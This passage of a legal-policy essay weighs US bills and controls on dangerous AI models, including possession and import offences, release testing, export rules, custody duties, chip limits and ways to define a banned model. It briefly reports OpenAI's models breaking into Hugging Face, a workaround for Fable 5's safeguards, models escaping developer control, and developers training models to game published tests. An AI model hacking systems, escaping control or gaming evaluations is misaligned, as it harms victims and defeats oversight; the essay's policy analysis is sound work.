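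Even if a download can count as an import, it may not when the copy is already in the United States. If an American company has put a copy of DeepSeek on a server in Ohio, someone in Texas who downloads that copy has brought nothing into the country, so he could argue that only the company imported it.

Criminal guilt also requires that the person acted "willfully", which in American criminal law usually means that he knew he was breaking the law. A student who had never heard of the ban would be safe from prison but could still face a civil penalty, which does not require willfulness. The claimed 20 years is therefore a plausible maximum for someone who knew about the ban and downloaded the file from China anyway, but an ordinary user should not have expected such a sentence.

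The bill would not punish keeping or using a Chinese model that is already in the country. The import ban would begin 180 days after the bill became law, so anyone could download models in the meantime and legally keep them, and the publicity might well encourage people to do so. A possession offence like Britain's would cover those earlier downloads, but it would also criminalise people who obtained the file lawfully.

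The import offence also applies regardless of how dangerous a model is. It would ban importing a Chinese model that translates menus but would not affect an American model that could hack into a hospital's systems. The bill defines AI to include any software that uses computation to help make decisions, so a Chinese spreadsheet program might count as AI if a court read the definition literally.

The ban would nevertheless cover some of the models that matter most for hacking. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, the open-weight models in the 2026 British tests described earlier, all come from Chinese companies. If Americans had no other downloadable models as good, an attacker in the United States might have to use a weaker one. But attackers elsewhere would keep theirs, and the hospital's security team could no longer lawfully import the same models to test its defences. Gupta and Reddie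 (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, object more broadly that the bill could stifle innovation and damage the American technical lead it aims to protect.

The bill could also, strangely, punish someone more harshly for downloading a free chatbot than for spending years improving AI for the Chinese military. The download could bring 20 years in prison. A person who intentionally does AI research for a Chinese organisation on the bill's list, which includes the People's Liberation Army, faces a fine of up to $1 million and the loss of federal licences, contracts and grants. Prosecutors could seek prison for the researcher if they showed that he had also exported technology.

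The 20-year penalty also looks high compared with existing law. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, which is close to the harm Hawley wants to prevent, carries up to 15 years under 18 U.S.C. 1831.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. It was still there in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It too will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

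### Tennessee's chatbot felony

Tennessee's bill dealt with chatbots that harm the people who talk to them. Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have added a part on AI to the state's criminal code. It would have made eight kinds of training a Class A felony, as PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* describes. These included knowingly training an AI to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, and training it to act as a companion. State senator Becky Massey introduced the bill in December 2025, and Representative Littleton sponsored a matching House version.

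The list also included training an AI to encourage suicide or homicide. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) called that part uncontroversial but warned that the rest would criminalise core features of virtually every major chatbot. The word "knowingly" would have done little to protect developers, because a company that designs a chatbot to be a friendly companion knows what it is training the chatbot to do, even if it has no reason to expect anyone to be hurt.

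In Tennessee, a Class A felony carries 15 to 60 years in prison, and someone without a serious criminal record would normally receive 15 to 25. First-degree murder has its own, heavier penalties.

| Crime in Tennessee | Class | Sentence range |
|---|---|---|
| Second-degree murder (a knowing killing) | A | 15–60 years |
| Training a companion chatbot, under the original bill | A | 15–60 years |
| Reckless homicide | D | 2–12 years |
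| Assisted suicide | D | 2–12 years |
| Criminally negligent homicide | E | 1–6 years |

Under the bill, the minimum sentence for training a chatbot to comfort lonely people would have been higher than the maximum for recklessly killing someone. There is a case for a long sentence when a developer deliberately trains a chatbot to encourage suicide, because one model can have the same conversation with thousands of people. But the bill put both acts in the same class of felony, so the developer of the comforting chatbot would have faced a penalty set for the worse conduct.

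The training provision would not have applied to someone who only downloaded a companion chatbot. But fine-tuning is further training, so a hobbyist who fine-tuned a model at home to respond more sympathetically might have been guilty of a Class A felony.

None of this became law. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, records that both chambers passed SB 1493 on 23 April 2026 and that it took effect on 22 May. The version that passed only requires TACIR, a state advisory commission, to study artificial intelligence and report by 31 January 2027.

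### Punishing the use of AI in a crime

Some proposals would add punishment for using AI to commit a crime, rather than for training, acquiring or holding a model. A New Mexico proposal would add a year in prison for AI-assisted crimes. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would double some fines for fraud committed with AI.

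Penalties of this kind preserve marginal deterrence and leave hobbyists alone. But police still cannot arrest the man before he attacks the hospital unless his preparations already amount to another crime.

An extra year in prison may not offset the help that AI gives an offender. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fraud carries a 5-year sentence and police catch half of those who commit it, so the expected penalty is 2.5 years. If AI helps the fraudster hide and his chance of being caught falls to 40%, the extra year raises the sentence to 6 years, but the expected penalty is only 2.4. The legislature would have to add 15 months to bring the expected penalty back to 2.5 years.

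The extra year also matters least for the worst crimes. It lengthens a 5-year sentence by a fifth and a 20-year sentence by a twentieth, and it adds nothing to a life sentence. Doubling a fine likewise adds nothing if the offender has no assets to collect.

Using AI does not obviously make a crime worse. A scam victim loses the same amount whether a person or a chatbot wrote the emails. AI may let one fraudster reach thousands of victims, but courts can already give longer sentences for more victims and larger losses, so a separate increase for using AI could count the same harm twice. It might also apply to a fraudster who used a chatbot only to correct his spelling, unless the law required that AI made the crime substantially easier or more harmful.

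A Florida proposal would instead make companies liable when their products aid crimes. This could work fairly well for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, because liability would give the company a strong reason to watch for and refuse dangerous requests. A large company is also easy to find and can usually pay.

Liability would work less well for open-weight models, because developers cannot see what people do with their copies. Developers might stop releasing weights, which would reduce the supply of models to both attackers and clinics. A start-up with too little money to pay damages might release them anyway. As in the shopkeeper example from the earlier discussion of fairness, almost any useful product can help a criminal. Requiring proof that a developer knew of a serious risk, or ignored an obvious one, would protect developers who had taken reasonable care.

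### Which bills punish possession more heavily than harm?

The table compares the maximum sentence in each bill with existing penalties for related harms. Actual sentences are often well below the maximum.

| Bill | Forbidden act | State of mind | Maximum | Penalty for related harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence; breaking the pause on advanced AI | Recklessness | 20 years | Up to 8 years for involuntary manslaughter; death or life for first-degree murder | In committee in autumn 2026 |
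| Hawley | Importing Chinese AI technology or exporting AI technology to China | Wilfulness | 20 years | Up to 15 years for stealing trade secrets for a foreign government | In committee in mid-2026 |
| Tennessee SB 1493, as introduced | Training a chatbot in any of eight ways, including to be a companion | Knowledge | 60 years, with a 15-year minimum | Up to 12 years for reckless homicide; up to 60 for second-degree murder | Became law only as a study |

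The Sanders–Casar bill would punish acquiring a model more heavily than federal law punishes some killings. Hawley's bill would do the same if a download counts as an import, although a person who already had the model could keep it without penalty. Tennessee's original bill would have punished some harmless training more heavily than reckless homicide, but it would not have punished possession.

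The high penalty is easiest to defend in the Sanders–Casar bill, because a real superintelligence could kill far more people than any ordinary criminal. It is harder to defend for someone who was merely reckless about what he downloaded. Congress could keep the 20-year penalty for people who knowingly build or run such a system and set a much lower maximum for reckless acquisition. The difference would also give someone who already holds such a system more reason not to run it.

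## Which controls would limit who can hold a model without a possession crime?

Governments can leave possession legal and still try to keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. They can control its release, its transfer to foreigners, the security of unreleased copies, or the chips needed to train and run it. These rules fall mostly on companies, so someone who downloads a model at home would rarely face prison under them. The most useful are testing before release and a duty to guard unreleased weights, because both apply while one developer still controls every copy, though neither does much about a model that is already public.

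### Testing before anyone can download

In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 set off an argument in Washington about open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions against Chinese developers, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

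Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would keep a hospital's security team from using the models without stopping someone who planned to attack the hospital.

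Amodei also wanted the United States to keep powerful chips out of China and act against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety testing before release. Only the testing rule would directly affect whether a dangerous file becomes public. It would apply only to developers of sufficiently capable models, and people who download models would have no new duties. Amodei did not propose a penalty or say what should happen to an open model that did badly, but the tests would achieve little unless the developer then had to fix the model or withhold it.

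He rejected the letter's claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the opposite in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

The most common criticism is that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of this. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, accepts that exempting smaller developers is the right answer to this objection, but adds that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. The firm also argues that withholding weights mainly hinders less capable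 attackers, since a state can train its own model or steal one. Withholding weights is still useful, because the man who plans to attack the hospital can do neither.

Other critics think the laboratories that keep their models closed are the greater danger. In the July incident that Sanders cited, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya points out that the defenders had to work with commercial models that restricted the skills they needed. The programmer who blogs as antirez expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a laboratory, and calls open weights the mildest of the risks. The incident is a good reason to regulate what laboratories do internally, but it does not show that the same models would have been safe if the public had held them.

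A larger weakness of the testing rule, which Amodei acknowledges, is that it would have to be global, because an American law cannot stop a developer in Beijing from putting weights online. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too.

### Who could stop a release?

The FRONTIER Act would let the US government suspend a dangerous model. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, after the longer discussion draft described earlier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. The biggest companies would also have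 to hire licensed outside evaluators. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. A developer that defied an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Punishing that developer would be much fairer than punishing a hobbyist for a file he did not understand, because the developer would know that the government had restricted that particular model.

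The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose no duties on a person who only downloads a model, because it defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or begun to. Retraining is less clear, because the 10^26-operation threshold counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. If the man retrained a downloaded model of that size, the government could argue he had become a frontier developer. He could answer that he had used only a tiny fraction of that computing power himself, and his reading of the bill seems better. If he lost, he would have to publish a safety report before sharing his copy, and a fine of $1 million a day would ruin him. Congress could avoid the problem by counting only each developer's own operations.

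Anthropic has written a narrower alternative. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A company that ignored the judge's order could be punished for contempt of court.

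Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from a hasty or political decision. The delay does little harm with a closed model, because the developer can still withdraw it when the order arrives. With an open-weight model, thousands of people might download the file while lawyers prepare the case. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but that helps only if the government learns of the release beforehand. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and would have to justify the order afterwards if the developer asked for a hearing.

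Both proposals also require the danger to be imminent, which makes them a poor fit for open-weight releases. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon after a year of laboratory work. The last chance to contain the model is before publication, when any attack is still at least a year away. A court could reasonably decide that the risk was serious but not imminent. A better test for open releases would be whether the developer was about to do something irreversible that made a catastrophe substantially more likely.

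Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft may also cover too few developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the policy framework behind it covers only developers of very large models, and only those with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A smaller company could publish a dangerous model without being subject to the rules.

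Neither proposal was close to becoming law. Anthropic's was still a private draft in early November. The FRONTIER Act was before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It faces the same January 2027 deadline as the Sanders–Casar and Hawley bills.

### Export control of weights

Export law restricts whom a holder may give something to. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the items that need an export licence. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that it excluded weights freely available to the public.

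The rule also allowed for progress in open models. National Law Review explains that the rule did not control any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open model, so each stronger open release would free some closed models from control. The rule also exempted models made by retraining open weights, unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open model had needed, whichever was higher. The home computer in the earlier example would need about 8,000 years to reach the lower of those limits, so nobody would cross it by accident.

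An ordinary holder could therefore keep a downloaded model, retrain it and send it abroad without breaking the rule. Only people with access to secret weights, such as a developer's employees, risked breaking it. Under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, an employee who wilfully sent such a file abroad without a licence could face up to 20 years in prison. Because the offence is sending the file, a thief who kept it at home would have to be prosecuted under other laws.

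The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but the announcement may not have removed the rule. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the January 2025 rule was still legally in effect.

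### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law in a new way when he ordered Anthropic not to give two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national without a licence. Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cited a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

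When the letter arrived, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government appeared to be worried about a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought it revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

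Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

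Both grounds are open to doubt. The second concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. A more basic problem is that Anthropic's customers sent questions to the company's computers and got answers back, without ever receiving the models. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

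The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use its access for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. With great effort, people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on their computers, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt that version. The essay accepts that giving someone the weights would probably count as releasing technology. Export law therefore provides a firmer basis for controlling files than conversations with a model, although the June order mainly stopped conversations.

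Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order was. Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that it had at least a plausible legal framework. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the department, thought the letter so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

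The US lifted the export controls in two stages, letting a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 on 26 June and removing the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that steps like these amount to a licensing system, even though the president had stated in an order of 2 June that the order did not authorise one.

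The order did show that the government can withdraw a closed model within hours without threatening any of its users. It also showed the risk of letting one official do this by private letter. People who had done nothing wrong, including security staff who might have used the models for defence, lost access for almost three weeks, and the public never saw the evidence. With an open-weight model, the same letter would have stopped the developer from sharing the file, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

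### A duty to keep weights secure

A custody duty legally requires the lawful holder of a dangerous thing to keep it secure. For AI, it would mainly apply to companies that keep powerful weights private, since a thief who copied the weights could use the model without the company's monitoring.

A duty to secure a model puts the penalty on the holder who can best prevent its theft. Before a theft, one company knows where every copy is and who can open it, and can pay for better security. Afterward, the police must search for an unknown number of copies, some in countries that will not help. The thief may be a foreign spy they can never arrest, and a hobbyist who later finds the file on a forum could not have prevented the theft. Punishing the hobbyist severely might discourage a few downloads, but securing the original would prevent all of them.

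The FRONTIER Act would require larger developers to explain how they protect private weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, follow their own plan, and pay for an independent audit every year. As an invented example, suppose a developer could repair a security fault for $50 million, and the fault would otherwise last 200 days. At $1 million a day, the fine could reach $200 million, so the repair saves money if the developer thinks it has more than a one in four chance of having to pay that fine. The yearly audit helps keep that chance high. Companies of this size are also much less likely than individuals to be unable to pay.

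The bill would make developers report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. Current state law is weaker. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large developers publish their security practices and report safety incidents within 15 days, with fines for violations. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described these duties when SB 53 was still a bill. But the law requires a report of stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, which is too late to warn the hospital. A report on the day of the theft would let hospitals strengthen their defences and let investigators watch for anyone offering the file.

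New York and Illinois have related laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports by AI developers, and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Overriding state laws would be worthwhile if the federal duty to report theft were stronger than the states' requirements, but not if Congress weakened that duty.

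Heavy fines for poor security can also tempt a company to hide a theft. A legislature could reduce the fine for companies that report quickly and set a much higher one for concealment, for the same reasons that support lower penalties for individuals who come forward. It could make managers personally liable for concealing a theft, just as Britain's generator offence makes managers liable if they knowingly let their company break the law.

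The FRONTIER Act's security plans cover only "nonpublic" weights, so a developer that publishes its weights no longer has to secure them. Without a control on release, a custody duty would punish a company whose model was stolen but not one that gave an equally dangerous model away.

### Counting chips instead of files

Mishcon de Reya argues that governments can realistically control only computing power, because chips are scarce and physically traceable while anyone can copy software at almost no cost. An inspector can count the chips in a building and return a month later to check whether any are missing, but nobody can track copies of a file this way.

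The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in 2025 based on this idea. Countries that joined would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. An H100 can do very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running continuously would take about 20 years to reach 10^25 operations and 200 years to reach 10^26. Someone below the limit could not secretly train a model that needed that much computation in any useful time.

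Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Sixteen H100s together have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion learned numbers at one byte each. Someone who could afford the chips could download a very capable model, retrain it and use it against a hospital without exceeding the limit. The agreement would slow the development of more dangerous models but would not take existing ones away from anyone.

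A limit on chips is also a possession rule, but for hardware. The agreement would bind governments, and each would have to decide how to punish people who broke it. A criminal penalty would be easier to justify for holding chips than for holding a file. Sixteen specialised chips cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take up more space than a desk, so few people would acquire them unknowingly, and most holders would be companies with lawyers. An owner could also comply by registering the chips or moving them to a monitored building. Smuggling would remain a problem, and Amodei already describes chip smuggling to China as rampant.

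*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the British campaign group ControlAI, proposes a compute licence for companies that operate large amounts of computing power and an application licence for companies that build products with powerful models. A regulator could require compute licence holders to check who their customers are and report suspicious work. If the man's model was too large for his own computer, he would have to rent chips from a company with a reason to notice what he was doing. A company that ignored these requirements could lose its licence, which might deter it more than a fine would.

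Application licences need a clear limit on who must hold one. Ordinary owners are unaffected if only companies that sell AI products need a licence. But if the requirement covers anyone who runs a powerful model, it includes a clinic that uses one for its own records, and running the model unlicensed becomes an offence much like unlicensed possession. American law already treats listed biological agents this way, which is reasonable for a few hundred laboratories but much less so for everyone who uses a popular model.

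### Insurance for released weights

A 2023 proposal would have required developers to buy insurance before releasing weights, with the amount of cover depending on how dangerous the model was. Its appeal was that it could limit releases without a ban. A developer with a harmless model would pay very little, while a developer whose model could help cause a disaster might keep the weights private because the insurance was too expensive. Insurance would also address the judgment-proof problem, because victims could collect from the insurer even if the developer had no money.

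Governments have not yet taken up the idea. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, and the FRONTIER Act relies on fines, evaluators and emergency orders. Mishcon de Reya observed in July 2026 that no precedent yet existed for treating a developer as negligent because someone used its open model in a large attack. Unless developers face a real prospect of paying damages, they have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily.

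Insurers would also struggle to set a price. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to $10 billion of damage, a fair premium would be about $1 million a year before the insurer's costs. But nobody knows the chance that precisely. If it could be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the fair premium could be between $100,000 and $10 million. Insurers might charge the highest figure to be safe, which would stop small developers from releasing useful models. Shavell warned of this problem with compulsory insurance in general.

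The risk also outlasts the insurance policy. An electricity company can shut down a dangerous plant and stop insuring it, but copies of a model remain in use after the developer has stopped paying premiums or gone bankrupt. A workable scheme would need the developer to make one large payment before release, perhaps into a fund to compensate victims. Even then, a victim would have to prove which model the attacker used, and an attacker who runs the model at home may leave no record of it.

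### Early action without punishing people for a file

The table shows who each control would burden. Its last column concerns someone who downloads a public model and keeps it at home.

| Control | Who must comply | What happens on breach | Could an ordinary holder be punished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's testing rule | Developers of highly capable models | Not specified | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers using more than 10^26 operations | Daily fines; criminal penalties for wilfully defying an emergency order | No, unless retraining makes him a developer |
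| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | A judge can suspend the model | No |
| Export control of weights | Anyone sending controlled weights to a foreigner | Up to 20 years for a wilful violation | No, because published weights are exempt |
| Custody duty | Developers with private weights | Fines | No |
| Limit on chips | Governments, then chip owners | Each country decides | Only for having too many chips |
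| Compute and application licences | Data-centre operators and makers of AI products | Loss of the licence | Only if the rule covers private use |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers that release weights | No release without cover | No |

A custody duty, which requires a company to guard its model against loss or theft, has the fewest drawbacks. It protects the model before a criminal has it, and it applies to a company that chose to build something dangerous and can afford to guard it. Clinics and hobbyists lose nothing. Legislators could adopt the duty even if they disagreed about whether open-weight models are good for society, because developers on both sides of that argument want to prevent theft.

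Testing before release could prevent more harm, since developers currently publish capable models on purpose, but it also has larger drawbacks. A mistaken test might keep a useful model from thousands of clinics and researchers. Independent evaluators and a quick appeal would reduce that risk. The government also needs the power to suspend a model, because a test result does not stop a developer that intends to publish anyway. For open weights, it should be able to pause a release briefly and then have to justify the pause to a judge, because a ruling after the weights are published would come too late.

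Export control is a weaker tool because it can stop an employee from sending secret weights to a foreign buyer, but it does nothing about an American who plans to attack an American hospital. Insurance depends on premiums that nobody can yet calculate.

If a model is already public, compute licences could still affect the man, but only if he has to rent chips. If it runs on his own computer, none of these controls lets the police take the model from him. They would have to wait until his preparations amounted to a crime, or rely on a possession offence.

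## Could anyone tell that a model is dangerous and who has it?

A possession offence would let the police take a public model from someone planning an attack before he carries it out, but only if the police find out that he has it and a court can decide that it is banned. Government testers can often show that a model is dangerous, but an ordinary owner can't repeat their tests, and the police would rarely know who has a copy. The fairest workable rule is probably a public list of banned models, with time for people to delete their copies.

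### Four definitions of a dangerous model

A legislature could define a banned model by the computing power used to train it, by its test results, by the purpose for which someone made or adapted it, or by naming it on a list. Each definition would cover some models it should not and miss others that it should.

| Definition | Would wrongly cover | Would miss | Can the holder tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
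| More than 10^25 training operations | Llama 3.1-405B | Kimi K2.5 | Only if the developer publishes the figure |
| A high score on hacking tests | The copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to defend itself | GPT-5.3 Codex, if the testers set a low limit on computing | Not without the tests |
| Made or adapted for attacks | The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI retrained for safety testing | Kimi K3 | Usually, if he adapted it himself |
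| Named on a public list | DeepSeek R1, on a list from early 2025 | GLM-5.3, on a list from June 2026 | Yes |

Training compute looks like the simplest definition because it is a single number, and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill uses it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, which it released in 2024. That model scores 129 on Epoch's index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took only 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scores 148. A limit of 10^25 would therefore ban the much weaker model and allow the stronger one. Raising the limit to 10^26 does not solve the problem. It would cover Grok 3, which scores 139, but probably not GPT-5, which scores 150. (Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and neither score measures danger directly.)

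Training compute has become a worse guide to ability since late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when it uses more computing power on each answer, which does not count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that even the training total is hard to count, because it is unclear whether to include the work of generating artificial training data or a run that failed halfway and had to restart. A company can ask its regulator, but a hobbyist who downloaded the model has no way to reconstruct the total. Even Epoch gives no figure for Kimi K2.6, a stronger open-weight model from April 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies that spend very large sums on AI, which makes sense for safety duties but does not help define what a private person may keep.

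A capability test comes closer to measuring what worries legislators, but a model gets the same score whether an attacker or a defender is using it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. A ban based on hacking scores would have barred Hugging Face from using that model unless the law exempted defenders.

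A purpose test, like "made or adapted" in British law, would not ban GLM-5.2. It might cover the copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI retrained for its own safety tests, but an exemption for authorised testing would solve that. The larger weakness is that the test would miss Kimi K3, which its developer released as a general model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks, and the man could still use it against the hospital.

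A list is the only definition an ordinary holder can apply by reading it, but it goes out of date quickly. In early 2025, officials might well have listed DeepSeek R1, then among the strongest open-weight models. By April 2026, people could download Kimi K2.6, which scores about 12 points higher on Epoch's index, so a ban on R1 would have achieved very little. A list that named GLM-5.2 when it came out in June 2026 would have missed its successor, GLM-5.3, which by October led Epoch's ranking of open-weight models for hacking.

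There are also far too many models for officials to examine each one. Özcan and colleagues point out that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight models that people have retrained to disable their safeguards. A list could cover all versions of a named model, but it would then include a copy that a clinic had retrained to summarise medical notes.

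A combination would work better than any of the four alone. A government laboratory could test the most capable models and publish the names of those that crossed a limit, and the possession offence would apply only to the models named. If someone had privately retrained a copy, prosecutors could rely on a purpose test and proof of further intent.

### Why the same model can pass one test and fail another

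Even the laboratory would have trouble deciding which models to list. In 2026 AISI, the British testing body, gave DeepSeek V4-Pro two kinds of hacking test. On short tasks it matched Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On a simulated company network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model weaker than Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell from the network results whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or was bad at long tasks. A ban on open models as capable as Opus 4.5 would cover DeepSeek V4-Pro only if capability were judged by the short tasks.

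Results also depend on how long testers let a model work. They usually set a limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how long a hacking task, in human working time, a model could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the limit rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found a similar effect with GPT-5.3 Codex, whose result rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. If the legal limit were 8 hours, the tester's choice of token limit would determine whether that model was lawful. Nobody can download GPT-5.3 Codex, but the same problem could arise with an open-weight model.

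Letting models submit several answers also improved their results across many kinds of test, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The paper recommends reporting ability at a range of computing budgets instead of as one score. That suits scientists, but a criminal court must decide whether or not a model counts as dangerous, so the law would have to set the computing budget and number of attempts for the test.

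A generous token budget would be safer, because an attacker could probably afford one. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Testers who stopped at 2.5 million tokens to save money would measure a much weaker capability than the man could use against the hospital. Even 100 million tokens may not show everything a model can do, since some results were still improving when AISI's tests ended.

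The software around a model also affects how dangerous it is. If a model can only write text, its owner has to try out its suggestions, while a model connected to a program that runs commands can check its own work and correct mistakes. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that risk increasingly comes from this combination and not from the model alone. Testing a model with good tools shows the danger more accurately, but the model may then be judged dangerous even though its owner has none of those tools and would not know how to build them.

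Further training can also change how dangerous a model is. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that tests of an open-weight model should include a reasonable range of changes that a malicious person could make. This is a sensible duty for a developer before release, but a poor basis for judging a holder, because the laboratory tests its own modified copy, not the holder's. Casper and colleagues note that even well-meant retraining can bring out harmful behaviour, so a clinic might make its copy more dangerous by accident.

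The NTIA definition described earlier deals with this by including any model that someone "could" easily modify to make it dangerous. That is a reasonable trigger for studying a model, but as a definition of a crime it would require a hobbyist to predict what an expert could do with his file. Developers may eventually be able to make such changes harder by removing dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but that one attempt with gpt-oss failed. Removing hacking skills is harder still, because defenders need almost the same ones.

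A test written into a statute may also become uninformative. AISI reported in May 2026 that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest of its short-form hacking tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours, so the tests could no longer measure those models' limits. Statutory tests would therefore need to be replaced regularly. Developers could train models to do well or badly on the tests if the government published them, but holders could not check their own copies if it kept them secret.

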